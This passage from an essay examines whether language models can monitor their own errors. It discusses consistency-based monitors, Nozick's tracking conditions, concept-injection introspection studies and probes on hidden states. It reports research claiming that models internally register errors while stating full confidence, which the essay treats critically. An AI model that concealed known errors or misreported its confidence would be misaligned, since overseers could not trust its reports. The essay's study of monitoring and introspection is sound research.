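Consistency predicts accuracy because when a competent model settles on an option, it is usually the right one. But consistency can't distinguish a firm right answer from a firm wrong one. In the table of invented cases, the model that puts 97% on A has a consistency of 0.88 whether A is right or wrong, so any monitor that uses only consistency must give both cases the same score. If the flags in the thousand-answer example mark low consistency, the 80 unflagged errors are the ones the system made with high consistency. A stricter threshold would catch them only by also flagging many of the 640 right answers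 that have similarly high consistency.

A model can learn falsehoods from its training text in the same way it learns facts. Yax and colleagues conclude that a model may not be able to detect such errors from the inside. That seems right for questions of pure recall, the only kind they tested, but a system that confidently gets a sum wrong could still find the mistake by redoing the sum. How well consistency transfers to a new domain also depends on the model's competence there. If the model has absorbed many common misconceptions in that domain, high consistency would be a much weaker sign that its answers are right.

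People may have a similar limitation. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence about what they saw followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. The comparison is loose because self-consistency in that experiment meant the chance of giving the same answer again. But if a system had to catch its confident errors to count as monitoring itself, much human confidence probably wouldn't count either.

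### Rating one answer and comparing two

A monitor could generalize across ways of expressing confidence as well as across subjects. Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether training GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on one way of expressing confidence carries over to another. They used two tasks. In the rating task, the model answers a question and gives its confidence as a number. In the comparison task, it sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly.

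The researchers made the training examples by sampling several answers to each question and measuring how often the most common one appeared. For the rating task, they converted that frequency into the share of answers with the same level of agreement that were correct. For the comparison task, the target was the question whose answers agreed more often.

Training on ratings helped most in familiar subjects. For GPT-4.1-mini, the AUROC of stated confidence rose by an average of 0.17 on new questions from the subjects used in training, but by only 0.05 on three new sets of questions. Training on comparisons did not improve the ratings at all:

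| New questions | AUROC of ratings before training | After training on ratings | After training on comparisons | After training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training on ratings did not reliably improve comparisons either. This is odd if the model has a single internal estimate of how likely it is to be right, because someone who can rate one answer at 80% and another at 60% can already say which is more likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues infer that the models learned the two tasks as separate routines. Each kind of training may instead have mainly taught a model how to express an estimate in one format, leaving the estimate itself largely unchanged.

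Training on both tasks together improved GPT-4.1-mini's ratings more than training on ratings alone, and improved its comparisons too. Llama's ratings also benefited, but its comparisons on the new questions were worse than after training on comparisons alone, with an AUROC against its own consistency of 0.66 instead of 0.69. A model's confidence can therefore carry over to medicine and law without carrying over to a different question about the same answers.

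## Must the alarm depend on the error itself?

A monitor could beat chance in law, medicine and arithmetic and still fail the test of counterfactual dependence. A rule that flags every hard question fails, for example, because it flags them even when the answer is right. To pass, a monitor's flags must depend on whether the answer was wrong.

### Tracking

The condition comes from a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1981. On his view, people know something only if their belief tracks the truth. Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, gives the two conditionals that define tracking: if the thing were not true, the person would not believe it, and if it were true, the person would believe it. Applied to a flag, they become:

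- Sensitivity: if the answer had been right, the system would not have flagged it.
- Adherence: if the answer had been wrong, the system would have flagged it.

A flag is sensitive to an error if it would go away under the smallest change that would have made the answer right. It adheres to the error if it would stay under small changes that leave the answer wrong, such as a different wrong digit or a reworded question.

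These conditions resemble a low false alarm rate and a high hit rate, but they compare an answer with what that same answer might have been, rather than one group of answers with another. The difference matters for the kitchen scale, which comfortably beats chance. Suppose a parcel weighs 1,010 grams, but the scale reads 995 and wrongly sorts the parcel as under a kilogram. The scale flags this answer because the reading is close to the limit. The smallest change that would have corrected the answer is a reading just above 1,000 grams. That is also close to the limit, so the scale would have flagged the correct answer too.

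Sensitivity is known to be hard to apply to mathematical beliefs. Because 7 × 8 could not be anything but 56, it makes no sense to ask what someone would believe if it were something else. Many experiments on error monitoring use maths problems, but they avoid this difficulty because a flag concerns the system's output. A system that wrote 54 could have written 56, so we can ask whether it would still have raised the flag.

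Barrington points out that Nozick's conditions closely match David Lewis's definition of causal dependence. For Lewis, one event depends on another if the first would happen with the second and would not happen without it. Lewis considers only the closest possible situation of each kind, but Nozick considers a range of nearby ones, so he requires a causal link that survives minor changes in circumstances. Barrington calls this stability.

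### When something else would have raised the alarm

Sometimes an event causes another that would have happened anyway. For example, someone throws a rock and breaks a window, but if they hadn't, a bird would have flown into the window and broken it. Philosophers call this preemption. Nozick considered a similar case, in which a grandmother sees her grandson running around and believes he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him at home and told her he was fine. She knows he is well, but she would have believed it either way.

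A monitor can be in the same position. Suppose a calculator checks each sum by redoing it, and sounds an alarm if the two results differ. If they agree, it runs a second check, which is faulty and always sounds the alarm. When the calculator gets a sum wrong, the error sets off the alarm through the first check. But if the sum had been right, the second check would have set off the same alarm, so the alarm fails sensitivity.

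Nozick responded by holding the method fixed. If the grandson had been ill and the grandmother had looked at him, she would have seen it. Barrington objects that Nozick gives no principled way of saying what her method was, which is the generality problem again. He also shows that preemption can occur within a single method. Perhaps the boy, if ill, would have sat reading in front of her, and she would have thought he was interested in the book. Narrowing the method to "watching him run around" doesn't help if, when ill, he would have run sluggishly and she would have explained it some other way. If the method includes exactly what she saw, she would have seen the same thing whether or not he was ill, and no belief could pass the test.

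Lewis's theory of causation avoids the problem by counting a chain of dependent steps as causation. The alarm depends on the mismatch that the first check found, and the mismatch depends on the error, so the error caused the alarm.

Preemption is a more serious problem for a theory of knowledge than for a test of monitoring. The faulty calculator sounds its alarm after every sum, so even the alarms that errors caused are useless to anyone listening, and it seems right that the calculator as a whole fails. An engineer can still show that the first check works by disconnecting the second. Monitoring is also a capacity that a system shows over many outputs, whereas knowledge is a property of single beliefs, so a system can still monitor itself even if something else would occasionally have raised the alarm.

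### Safety instead of sensitivity

Many philosophers have replaced sensitivity with a condition called safety. One reason is that Nozick's theory allows people to know that they have hands without knowing that they are not handless brains in vats. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, the main defenders of safety are Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa, who hold roughly that people know something only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. Williamson and Sosa allow no false beliefs in similar situations, while Pritchard allows a few, as long as those situations are not too similar to the actual one.

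A flag is safe if the system could not easily have raised it on a right answer. A flag can be safe without being sensitive. Suppose someone asks a language model for next week's lottery numbers, and a simple rule flags every answer to questions of this kind. The model could not easily have been right, so the rule could not easily have raised a false alarm, and the flag is safe. But the rule would have flagged the numbers even if they had been right, so the flag is not sensitive.

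Safety therefore allows rules that respond only to the question, as long as the questions are hard enough. It works like the reliability bar, but applies only to similar cases. It is also vague in a similar way, since Williamson himself doubts that anyone can say exactly which cases are similar enough. Sensitivity is the better condition for finding out whether a monitor responds to errors or to something that occurs alongside them.

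### How difficulty imitates monitoring

Suppose a system answers 500 hard questions and 500 easy ones, and gets 40% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones wrong. A monitor randomly flags 50% of the answers to the hard questions and 10% of the answers to the easy ones.

| | Wrong answers | Flagged | Right answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 200 | 100 (50%) | 300 | 150 (50%) |
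| Easy questions | 50 | 5 (10%) | 450 | 45 (10%) |
| All questions | 250 | 105 (42%) | 750 | 195 (26%) |

The monitor flags 42% of the errors and 26% of the right answers. This gap is nearly five times its standard error and corresponds to a d' of 0.44 and an AUROC of 0.58. It arises because the monitor flags hard questions more often, and 80% of the errors are on hard questions, compared with 40% of the right answers. In each row that covers one kind of question, the monitor flags right and wrong answers equally often.

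People's confidence ratings can benefit from the same effect. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) describes an extreme case in which half the trials of a visual task show nothing and half are perfectly clear. People would get 50% of the blank trials and 100% of the clear ones right. If they reported low confidence on every blank trial and high confidence on every clear one, they would flag all their errors and only a third of their right answers, for an AUROC of 0.83. Yet they would have no idea which of their guesses on the blank trials were wrong.

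Rahnev and Fleming then reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast. A program had adjusted the contrast throughout to keep accuracy near 71%. When they included all the contrast levels instead of only each person's most common one, the average AUROC rose by 0.034 and the average M-ratio by 0.178, although task performance was no different. So the M-ratio corrects for how good people are at a task on average, but not for a mixture of easy and hard trials.

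The remedy is to compare answers to the same question. An experimenter can ask a language model each question several times, keep the questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and check whether the monitor flags the wrong answers more often than the right ones. For the monitor in the table, this comparison gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Sorting questions by difficulty, as Devic and colleagues did for trace length, is less thorough because questions in the same difficulty grade still differ, including in topic, length and wording. The disadvantage of using the same question is that this method excludes every question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, including those on which it reliably makes the same mistake.

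If a model's answers to each question never vary, a researcher can at least measure how well the question alone predicts errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes on hidden states with a classifier that uses only features of the prompt, such as its length, its subject and any year it mentions. A probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it outperforms this classifier. If it doesn't, it might just be detecting that a question mentions a date after the model's training data ended, such as 2025.

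### Two answers to one question

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made the same-question comparison with Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that passes each fragment of text through the same layers four times. Kirin gave the model logic puzzles, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to judge as true, false or unknown, and sampled four solutions to each puzzle. Kirin then applied a probe to the hidden states from the first 48 fragments of each solution, using only solutions that had not stated an answer by that point.

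In the first test, the probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. But a prediction based only on the length of the question and the number of steps in the proof reached 0.686. Kirin then ran a second test on 1,164 new puzzles, combining the word probabilities with six facts about each puzzle. That combination scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Using both gave 0.734, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no improvement.

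The same-question comparison gave a clearer result. Across 73 pairs, each with one right and one wrong solution to the same puzzle, the probe gave the right solution the better score 74% of the time, with a 95% interval from 64% to 83%. Scoring by word probabilities and puzzle facts instead favored the right solution 52% of the time. So the probe was detecting something besides difficulty.

The probe may have been responding to how soon a solution stated its answer rather than to the error itself. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong solution stated its answer sooner than the right one. The probe favoured the right solution in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the others. A simple classifier given only the words in the same 48 fragments did about as well as the probe. On school maths problems the probe was right in 53% of pairs, and on another version of the model it was right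 in 57%. Neither result was distinguishable from guessing.

If the probe does detect haste, it is hard to say whether its score depends on the error. Barrington discusses a similar case, in which someone sees lightning nearby and expects to hear thunder. Whether they would still have expected thunder if none were coming depends on why there was none. They would not have expected it if the lightning had never struck, but they would have if it had struck silently. Lewis rules out reasoning that the lightning would never have struck, which philosophers call backtracking because it changes an earlier cause. Nozick has to allow it, or nobody could know that thunder was coming.

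Haste could cause both the model's error and the probe's score. In that case, the score would have been different if the model had taken its time and got the puzzle right, but the same if it had hurried and got the puzzle right by luck. Only the second comparison isolates the error, because it keeps the haste and removes the mistake. A strict reading of the bar therefore requires the flag to respond to the mistake or to one of its effects, and excludes signals that only share a cause with it. That may be too strict, because a pilot who notices that she is tired and rechecks her figures is surely monitoring herself in some sense, even though she has noticed a cause of errors rather than an error.

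### Injecting a thought

An experimenter can avoid common causes by making a change directly. One way is to plant mistakes in a model's written reasoning, but anyone who reads the text can see them. Concept injection changes the model's hidden states without changing the text.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this method on Anthropic's Claude models. To find a pattern for a concept such as bread, he recorded the model's hidden states after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one, adding the pattern on only some trials. Since the text was identical across trials, any difference in the answers must have come from the pattern.

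This is an unusually direct test of counterfactual dependence, but it tests whether a model can detect tampering rather than its own mistakes. A model that detects an inserted pattern for bread might be unable to detect that it has just got a sum wrong.

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness when its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
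- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the influence stays inside the model and does not pass through text that the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers a fact about its own state before reporting it, so the report is more than the state turning directly into words.

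Grounding means that the model's report would change if the internal state it describes were different. Internality excludes one trial in which the model denied noticing anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" for no reason, and then said that it did detect an injected thought. The last criterion is meant to exclude a model that completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" because someone stimulated neurons that make it say that word. Lindsey did not test this criterion directly, but he treats a model's yes-or-no answers about whether it notices an injected thought as indirect evidence, because the model can't produce them just by saying the injected concept.

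Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept and named it on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In Nozick's terms, its reports do well on sensitivity but badly on adherence. The injections did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Random patterns had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100.

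The same control gave a different result for a much smaller model. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. It found that injection pushed the model towards "yes" on these questions too, by enough to explain all of its apparent detection.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to error detection. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he injected the pattern for bread into the hidden states from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The word was just as out of place in both cases, so the model's judgement depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. The model was therefore checking whether the output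 matched what it had been about to produce. A check of this kind could catch a slip, but not a false answer that matched the model's earlier state.

### Detecting something without knowing what

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma-3-27B produces these reports. By default the model answers that it detects nothing, and features in its later layers promote this "No". Other features, soon after the point of injection, respond to the added pattern and suppress those later features. The earlier features vary with the injected concept, but they converge on a common set of later features.

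The simplest alternative, that some concepts happen to lie along a single direction that makes the model say yes, cannot explain all of the model's detections. If it did, reversing an injected pattern should make a yes less likely. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between them in each direction. In 23% of the pairs, the model detected both injections.

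Gemma could detect injected thoughts only after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Before that training, it reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Some of the trained model's misses also seem to come from its tendency to refuse requests. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusal, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

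Naming the injected concept relied on mostly separate mechanisms in later layers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reached a similar conclusion from the behaviour of two larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, into which they injected 821 concepts. Qwen detected 53.9% of the injections at its best layer, but named no more than 13.9% correctly at any layer. When it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time.

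The model's wrong guesses were common, concrete, pleasant words. If it had partial access to the concept, they should have been related to the right word, like "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald also had the model say the injected word at the start of the conversation, which helped it name the concept more than it helped it detect the injection. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then works out or makes up what it is.

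Some of these reports were not specific to injection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that another model had received an injected thought as to report that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, where its reports about itself were more distinctive, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It detected injected thoughts more often than that at the same layer, so the injection had some specific effect, but the raw detection rate overstates it.

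An alarm can be useful without identifying its cause. A smoke alarm doesn't identify what is burning, and a model could usefully flag an answer without locating the mistake. But if the model responds to anything unusual, an injected thought may be only one of many things that trigger its alarm.

### Any strangeness will do

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual on every trial with an injection, so a model that detected only unusual states would score the same as one that detected injections. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the hidden states alone and told the model at the start of the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up constantly.

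When Gemma-3-27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it reported an injection on 10.9% of trials with a real one, 48.5% of gaslight trials, and no ordinary trials. The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one version of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B identified 40% of real injections correctly and labeled 38% as prompt manipulations.

Gemma's reports depend on the injection when the only alternative is an ordinary trial, which is all that Lindsey's design can show. That dependence fails once the alternatives include a strange prompt. The reports fail Nozick's test if a strange prompt counts as a nearby possibility. It probably should for a model that the public uses, because people send it strange prompts every day.

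Much smaller changes can also cause false reports. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma-3-27B a plain grey image and asked what it saw and whether it had an injected thought. The model detected and named the injected concept, without claiming to see it, on 35% of trials, but this fell to 3% when the image showed an unrelated object. Under the original wording, the model made only 3 false reports in 972 trials without an injection, but with a reworded prompt it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, offering associations such as "temptation" for an apple. Nozick's conditions require a more stable link between injections and reports than one that disappears when the question is rephrased.

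### A rule that measures size

Singh and colleagues also describe a rule that would pass many of these tests. It prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state exceeds a threshold. If injection makes hidden states larger, the rule's reports would be accurate and would depend causally on the injection, with no text in between, even though nothing in the rule represents what an alteration is.

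The rule makes a prediction that experimenters can check. The size of a hidden state is its length as a vector. If someone adds a pattern at right angles to the hidden state, and the pattern is α times as long, then

new length = old length × √(1 + α²)

With α at 3, the hidden state becomes about 3.2 times as long, and with α at 6, about 6.1 times. Because there are thousands of dimensions, a random pattern is almost always nearly perpendicular to the hidden state, so it should trigger the rule just as a pattern for bread does.

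Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, ran this comparison on three models. Each prompt listed ten labelled words. The researchers injected a concept at one of them, with α between 3 and 6, or made no change, and the model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". On average, the models found the right word on 44% to 66% of trials, where a random choice among the ten would be right 10% of the time. They then replaced the concepts with random patterns of the same size:

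| Model | Reports an injection, random pattern | Reports an injection, no change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.6% | 6.7% |

Random patterns caused no more reports than doing nothing, so these models are not simply reporting any large pattern. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best in earlier trials, which probably inflated the scores for real concepts. But this selection does not weaken the conclusion, because a rule based on size would respond to large random patterns too. The result also counts against the idea that the models detect unusual states in general. It is less clear that it answers Singh and colleagues, since a strange prompt activates meaningful concepts, as the effective injections do.

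Zou and colleagues found two small groups of attention heads behind the reports, which they call gate heads and router heads. Gate heads influence whether the model reports an injection, and router heads, in a later layer, influence which word it chooses. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal state, the models mostly stopped reporting injections, even though the router heads still carried the location. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence that the reports are not a direct translation of the injected pattern into words. But a burglar alarm with a sensor on each window and a master switch has the same structure. Turning off the switch silences the alarm while the sensors still register which window is open, and this doesn't make the alarm aware of its sensors.

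### Is a causal link enough?

The size rule's reports would count as introspection under the looser definition that Song and colleagues were responding to. That definition requires only that a report be accurate and that the internal state it describes helped cause it. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call this definition lightweight because the model does not need immediate or privileged access to its own states.

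The definition still excludes some reports. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it said that it had read the poem aloud several times. It cannot do this, and was most plausibly imitating how human writers describe their work. They accept a different case, in which Gemini correctly judged that its temperature, or randomness setting, was low, reasoning that its recent replies had been consistent and predictable. The setting had influenced those replies, which in turn influenced the judgement. Lindsey's internality criterion would exclude this case because the causal path runs through the model's own text.

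Singh and colleagues require more than a causal link. They require second-order computation, in which one internal state represents something about another, for example that the answer came from a guess. Every layer of a language model takes earlier hidden states as its input, so responding to a hidden state cannot be enough. They compare the difference between responding to a state and representing something about it to the difference between an ordinary program, which uses the values in memory, and a reflective program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

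The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Comșa and Shanahan aim to define a minimal kind of introspection, while Singh and colleagues criticize claims about a stronger kind. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's error flags needs only a stable causal link. Such a link is too weak to support claims about a minimal self, since even a parity check has one. But nobody knows how to test directly whether a model meets the stronger requirement. Singh and colleagues say that even a model that passed their three-way test would not have met it, and that a model could represent its own states without distinguishing those caused by a prompt from those caused by an injection.

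They do suggest that better evidence would show the supposed monitor responding to the various conditions it is meant to represent, and other parts of the system using its signal as information about the system's own processing, for instance to hedge an answer. Experimenters should also separate the condition from the cue that usually accompanies it. To test the size rule, they would look for large hidden states without an injection and injections that don't change a hidden state's size. For errors, the corresponding cases are hard questions that the system gets right and easy ones that it gets wrong.

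## Does an internal error signal count if the model does not use it?

An internal signal can depend on an error and still make no difference to what a model does. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The model was asked how much milk 52 cows give in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. It correctly got 260 litres a day, but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and answered 7,800. When asked, it rated its confidence 5 out of 5, but a probe on its hidden states gave the solution an error score of 0.93 out of 1.

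Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model knew it was wrong and didn't say so. But the experimenters read the probe's score, and the model may have had no access to it. Similarly, when a blood test reveals an illness before the patient feels anything, the doctor is the one who has detected it.

A system may receive an error signal even if it can't act on it. Nelson and Narens allowed for a monitor that is fully informed but powerless. A security guard locked in a control room is still monitoring the building, even though he can't stop a burglar. If he goes home, the screens still show the burglar, but nobody is monitoring the building. A probe with a high AUROC shows that a model contains an error signal, but finding out whether the model receives that signal takes a different kind of experiment.

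### Stopping a model early

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" and try another approach. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split reasoning traces at words like this. Another language model found the answer in each piece and marked it right or wrong. The researchers then trained probes to predict the mark from the reasoning model's hidden state at the end of the piece. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on maths problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles.

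They then used the maths probe to stop the model early. As soon as the probe's estimated probability that the current answer was right rose above a threshold, they took that answer as final. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens (fragments of text) and got 88.2% of the problems right, compared with 88.6% when it ran to the end. With a threshold of 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe with about the same amount of text.

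Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are right but fail to use this information. The savings show that the hidden states contain information that could have ended the reasoning sooner, but not that the model ignores it. A student who is sure of an answer may still recheck it if half an hour of the exam is left, and training that rewards only correct final answers does little to discourage extra checks. To find out whether the model uses the signal, an experimenter would have to change it and see whether the model stops sooner or later. Zhang and colleagues left the signal unchanged and stopped the reasoning themselves.

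A probe that detected only whether a question was easy could also have produced much of the saving. It would stop the model at its first answer to an easy question, which is usually right, and let it continue on hard ones. It would also do better than stopping after a fixed number of answers, which ignores difficulty. One result suggests that the probe detected more than difficulty. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points higher at the end of a piece of reasoning than a tenth of the way through, although the question was the same throughout. But later hidden states might just reflect difficulty more clearly, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

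### How much of the signal is difficulty?

Yuan and colleagues compared models' internal error signals with their stated confidence. They trained a probe for each model on the hidden state at the end of its solutions to 100 maths problems. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.67, because it averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones. In a separate analysis of 89 solutions by the same model, the probe's AUROC was lower, at 0.80.

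The probe predicted errors almost as well from the hidden state at the end of the first step, with an AUROC of 0.79. A classifier given only the words of that step reached 0.59, and Yuan and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of how much the model conceals. But the hidden state also reflects the question, which the classifier was not given, so some of the gap may come from information about the question rather than from concealment.

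To control for difficulty, the researchers had models attempt 50 problems five times each. They kept the problems that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and compared the probe's scores for the correct and incorrect solutions. The table gives the difference between the two average scores, d, in standard deviations. If the two sets of scores form bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is Φ(d / √2), the same formula used for trace length.

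| Model | AUROC across questions | Problems with mixed results | Gap on the same question (d) | Implied AUROC on the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.95 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.85 | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The last model is the only reasoning model in the table, and its wrong solutions had slightly lower error scores than its right ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model was right too often to leave enough mixed problems, but Qwen2.5-7B had one fewer mixed problem and still showed a gap. With so few problems, a real effect could easily go undetected, so this result is only weak evidence against one. Still, the evidence for hidden error detection in this model comes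 from comparisons that problem difficulty could explain.

A rough calculation shows how far difficulty alone could go. Qwen2.5-3B had mixed results on 18 of the 50 problems, so on the other 32 its five solutions were all right or all wrong. Suppose that those 32 divide evenly, and that half the solutions to the mixed problems are right. Of the right solutions, 64% then belong to problems that the model always solves and 36% to mixed ones. Of the wrong solutions, 64% belong to problems that it never solves and 36% to mixed ones. A signal that registered only which of the three groups a problem belonged to would have

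AUROC = 0.64 + 0.36 × (0.64 + 0.36 / 2) ≈ 0.94

The first term covers right solutions to problems the model always solves, which score higher than every wrong solution. The second covers right solutions to mixed problems, which score higher than wrong solutions to problems the model never solves and tie with the other wrong solutions. A signal that sorted questions perfectly but had no information about the particular solution could therefore come within about 0.02 of the probe's best score.

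Yuan and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 12 solutions to the same problem. The problem's difficulty is the same for every solution, so it cannot help the probe choose. If the probe's AUROC of 0.95 held within a single problem, it would rank a right solution above a wrong one 95% of the time. At least one solution was right for 88% of problems with Qwen2.5-3B and 91% with Qwen2.5-7B. Choosing the solution with the lowest error score gave an accuracy of 62% for the 3B model, compared with 56% for a random choice. For the 7B model, it gave 70%, compared with 72% for a random choice. Choosing the most common answer gave 75% for both models. Over all six comparisons, the probe beat a random choice by an average of 1.5 percentage points.

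### Moving the needle

The researchers tried three other ways of using the signal to improve the models' answers. In the first, they subtracted the probe's error direction from the hidden states while the models were working. Accuracy rose by at most 4 points, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points.

They also had the models retry their solutions. Retrying every problem lowered accuracy by 3 points, and using the probe to choose between the first and second attempts left accuracy unchanged. Even when the researchers requested retries only for answers that were actually wrong, accuracy rose by just 1 point. The 3B model got 40% of the problems wrong at first, so it repaired about one error in 40. Even a perfect monitor would barely help a model that so rarely repairs its errors, so this failure is little evidence about the signal.

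Finally, they copied hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. Blending the copied and original states equally reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero. The copied states evidently did not fit the reasoning in the new attempt. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which they count among the failures. Those last two percentages fit a sample of 15 problems, so the gain may be only two more correct answers.

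Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. That would be a good reason not to expect better answers from editing the signal, but it would not show that the model lacks a monitor. Moving the needle of a fuel gauge doesn't put petrol in the tank, but it can show whether the driver uses the gauge, because a driver who does will stop for petrol when the needle is moved to empty. The equivalent test for a model is to change the error signal and see whether the model's stated confidence or rate of rechecking changes. These experiments measured only whether the model's answers improved.

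### A signal that reaches the verdict

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) put 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B. They then showed the model each question again with its own answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Finally, they showed it this yes-or-no verdict and asked for a second answer.

Gemma flagged 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, and accepted the rest. Its first answers were right 75.5% of the time, so in 1,000 answers it would flag about 78 of 245 errors and 15 of 755 right answers.

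precision = 78 / (78 + 15) ≈ 0.84

Gemma's d' was 1.67, compared with 1.1 in the thousand-answer example, where precision was 0.43. Its flags are much more reliable than those in the example, but it misses two-thirds of its errors because its threshold for answering "no" is very strict.

Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted. About a third of the new answers were right in both groups, and overall accuracy rose to 79.2%.

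In the checking prompt, a line break came after Gemma's answer and before the instruction to verify it. Gemma processes text in order, so its hidden state at the line break can depend on the question and the answer but not on the instruction. A probe on that state predicted Gemma's verdict (not whether the answer was actually wrong) with an AUROC of 0.99, or 0.96 among wrong answers alone. This suggests that Gemma's verdict was largely determined before it processed the instruction.

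Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether the hidden state at the line break helps cause the verdict. On 1,000 questions, they replaced the model's initial encoding of the answer with an average over other answers, and d' fell from 1.17 to 0.09. When they restored the original hidden state at the line break alone, in a middle layer, d' recovered to 0.89. Restoring the state one position later had no effect, even though a probe could read the verdict equally well there. AUROC could not have shown that only the signal at the line break contributed to the verdict.

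Erasing only the hidden state at the line break had almost no effect. But erasing it together with the state at the last word of the answer did more damage than erasing the last word's state alone. In one layer, d' was 0.31 when both were erased and 0.82 when only the last word's state was. Each position can apparently compensate for the loss of the other. A researcher who erased only the line-break signal would therefore have wrongly concluded that Gemma did not use it.

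Restoring the hidden state at the line break is enough to bring back most of Gemma's error detection, but the experiment is less conclusive about whether that state contains a finished judgement. The state may contain a copy of the answer as well as an evaluation of it, so later layers could have judged the answer afresh.

Question difficulty seems to explain little of Gemma's performance. With the answer scrambled and the question intact, Gemma could hardly separate its errors from its right answers. Qwen2.5-7B, the other model in the study, still had a d' of 0.83 with the same scrambling, down from 1.44. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that Qwen could infer a good deal about its likelihood of error from the question alone.

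Another experiment kept the questions but changed the answers. Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to these questions, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by another model, 11% of obviously wrong ones and 2% of answers from unrelated subjects. Its verdict therefore depends on the answer as well as the question, although it is worst at rejecting its own mistakes.

Gemma also appears to leave some information unused. When it changed a wrong answer, a probe at the line break predicted whether the change would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.61. The model's stated confidence and the strength of its verdict were nearly useless for predicting this. The probe's prediction is weak, but it suggests that the hidden state contains some information about whether Gemma can correct an error, and this information was absent from the reports that the researchers collected.

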